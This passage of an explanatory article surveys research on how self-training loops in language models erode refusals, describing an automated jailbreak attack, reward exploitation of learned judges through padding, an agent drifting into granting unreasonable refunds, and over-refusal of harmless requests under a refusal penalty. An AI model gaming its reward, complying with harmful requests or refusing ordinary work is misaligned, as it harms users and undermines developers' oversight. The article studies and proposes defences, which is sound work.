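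Wang and colleagues also ran 20 rounds of a loop based on Dr. Zero with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They tested it with 50 harmful requests, using an automated attack that searches for text to add to a request so that the model complies. The average harmfulness of its responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell. The attack already worked well before any self-training, and the half-point rise comes from one model. In a second system, agents talked to one another and stored summaries of what they learned. Over 20 rounds, their resistance to the attack weakened more slowly than in the first system, but their accuracy on the misconceptions test fell more steeply. The paper also describes posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Neither the second system nor Moltbook trains a model on tasks it has set itself.

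### Do checkable rewards make these loops safer?

Zhao and colleagues argue that taking the reward from a real environment, such as a Python interpreter, helps prevent a model from exploiting it as it could exploit a learned reward model. The experiments with learned judges support this. In SCOPE, padding an answer could raise its score from the judge, but padding doesn't change an interpreter's result.

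An interpreter, however, checks only the answer to the puzzle, which has no bearing on which requests a model should refuse. Refusals fell to about the same level with Absolute Zero as with EVOL-RL, whose rewards come from a vote. When Liu and colleagues penalised responses that an existing judge model rated as unsafe, refusals fell less, but the models also gained less ability. A checkable reward is still the better basis for scoring puzzles, but a developer who wants to preserve refusals has to measure and protect them separately.

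### Can anyone predict where an open-ended system will go?

Some of the researchers behind open-ended systems raised this concern early. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether the creativity of such systems "can be productively and predictably controlled". Clune and Lehman also worked on POET.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is fixed, so an observer can at least expect behaviour that earns a high reward. An open-ended system keeps producing novelty without a stable objective, and its outputs become less and less like anything observers have seen.

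One reply is that the language-model systems are much less open-ended than this. Absolute Zero has a fixed reward and three fixed types of puzzle. Nobody can predict its next program, but it is easy to predict that its programs will generally get harder. Even Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires that an observer get better at predicting a system's later products after seeing more of its history.

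But knowing the reward didn't help anyone predict the side effects. Absolute Zero's reward doesn't involve refusals, yet they became less frequent. This weakens the reply even for systems with narrow tasks, because the risk may lie in behaviour that the tasks don't involve.

Hughes and colleagues want researchers to continue with open-ended systems despite these risks and to work on safety at the same time, partly because the solutions may depend on how the system works. They also regard many of the safety problems as practical defects that already limit current systems, so solving them would make the systems more usable as well as safer. This gives developers a motive to work on control, but only for problems that make their systems less usable. For example, a model that solved more puzzles but refused fewer harmful requests would still look like a success on every benchmark in the Absolute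 Zero paper.

### Are the gains too small to matter yet?

The Llama model that wrote the "uh-oh" passage improved only slightly during its training. Training the proposer also added little to Absolute Zero's scores, and some researchers argue that self-play can't take a model beyond what its base model could do. On this view, these training loops are too weak to produce a dangerous new ability, and worrying about them is premature.

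That may be right about new abilities at this scale, but the measured harm didn't require them. The models with lower refusal rates answered harmful requests with knowledge they already had. The gains also aren't always small. Self-play SWE-RL raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on real bug reports by 10.4 points, and most of the safety measurements come from much smaller models.

Developers could also restore refusals afterwards, since they normally do safety training late. Shao and colleagues tried a light version of this on the general 7B Absolute Zero model, and its safe rate rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it began training itself. More intensive training might do better. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), which studied agents that adapt after deployment, found that current alignment methods based on reinforcement learning gave limited protection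 against later drift, so the restored refusals might not last if the model kept training itself.

### Logs, samples and filters

Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every change a system makes to itself, saved versions that developers can return to, and safety tests before each update takes effect. They also recommend running generated code in isolation, with hard limits on memory, network and file access. They present these measures as necessary but not sufficient and did not test them on self-training models.

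Proposed tasks are easy to log, but someone has to read them. Wang and colleagues suggest that people review a subset. If 1% of tasks have a particular fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If one task in 10,000 has it, the chance is only 3%, although a full Absolute Zero run could contain about ten such tasks. The tasks change during training, so reviewers would need a new sample from each stage.

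Sampling works best for common faults that a reader can recognise, such as ill-posed questions. For faults a program can recognise, Wang and colleagues propose fixed rules, such as blocking certain keywords, but acknowledge that these miss new or context-dependent risks. A more basic difficulty is that a model can become less safe after training on harmless-looking tasks, as in the experiments by Shao and colleagues. A filter or a reader looking for harmful content would have approved those tasks.

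### Safety tests during training

Testing the model directly avoids this problem. Absolute Zero generates up to 1,920 responses per step, mostly to measure the difficulty of its tasks. Giving the model the 520 harmful requests from Liu and colleagues' test every ten steps would add less than 3% to the number of responses, though the added responses would also need to be judged. Liu and colleagues found that refusals fell by roughly one point every ten steps at first, so a few rounds of testing would have revealed the decline.

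Drift can also happen faster. Shao and colleagues studied a customer-service agent that learned from stored experience while its weights stayed fixed. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to please customers. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. A test run only every 50 rounds could have missed this for many rounds, and testing the agent on a list of criminal requests wouldn't have revealed it.

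Wang and colleagues propose measuring how far the model's outputs have moved from the original's, and returning to an earlier version when the distance passes a threshold. But useful learning also changes the outputs, so a threshold strict enough to catch a loss of refusals might undo most of the training. Directly testing the behaviour that matters seems preferable. Returning to an earlier version also leaves the cause in place, so the same training would probably lead to the same decline.

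Liu and colleagues try to prevent the decline instead. They identify the internal features that contribute most to refusals, 1.2% to 1.8% of those they examined, and add a penalty for changing them:

new objective = original objective − λ × change in the refusal features

With this penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95% throughout training, and the models gained about as much ability as without it. Switching off the features in the Llama model lowered its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, so the features matter, but other parts of the model also contribute to refusals. The penalty also led the models to refuse up to 18% of harmless requests. The paper gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, so it is unclear how strong a penalty the results required.

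A self-proposed curriculum could also include refusals among its tasks. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), one model plays both an attacker, which writes harmful requests, and a defender, which responds to them. A judge scores each response from 1 for a refusal or safe redirection to 5 for full compliance, and whatever one role gains the other loses. This rewards the defender for refusing, but it reintroduces a judge that the model could learn to exploit, and it could teach the model to refuse too much. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that, for agents that learn from stored experience, a record of past refusals made them safer but led them to complete fewer harmless tasks.
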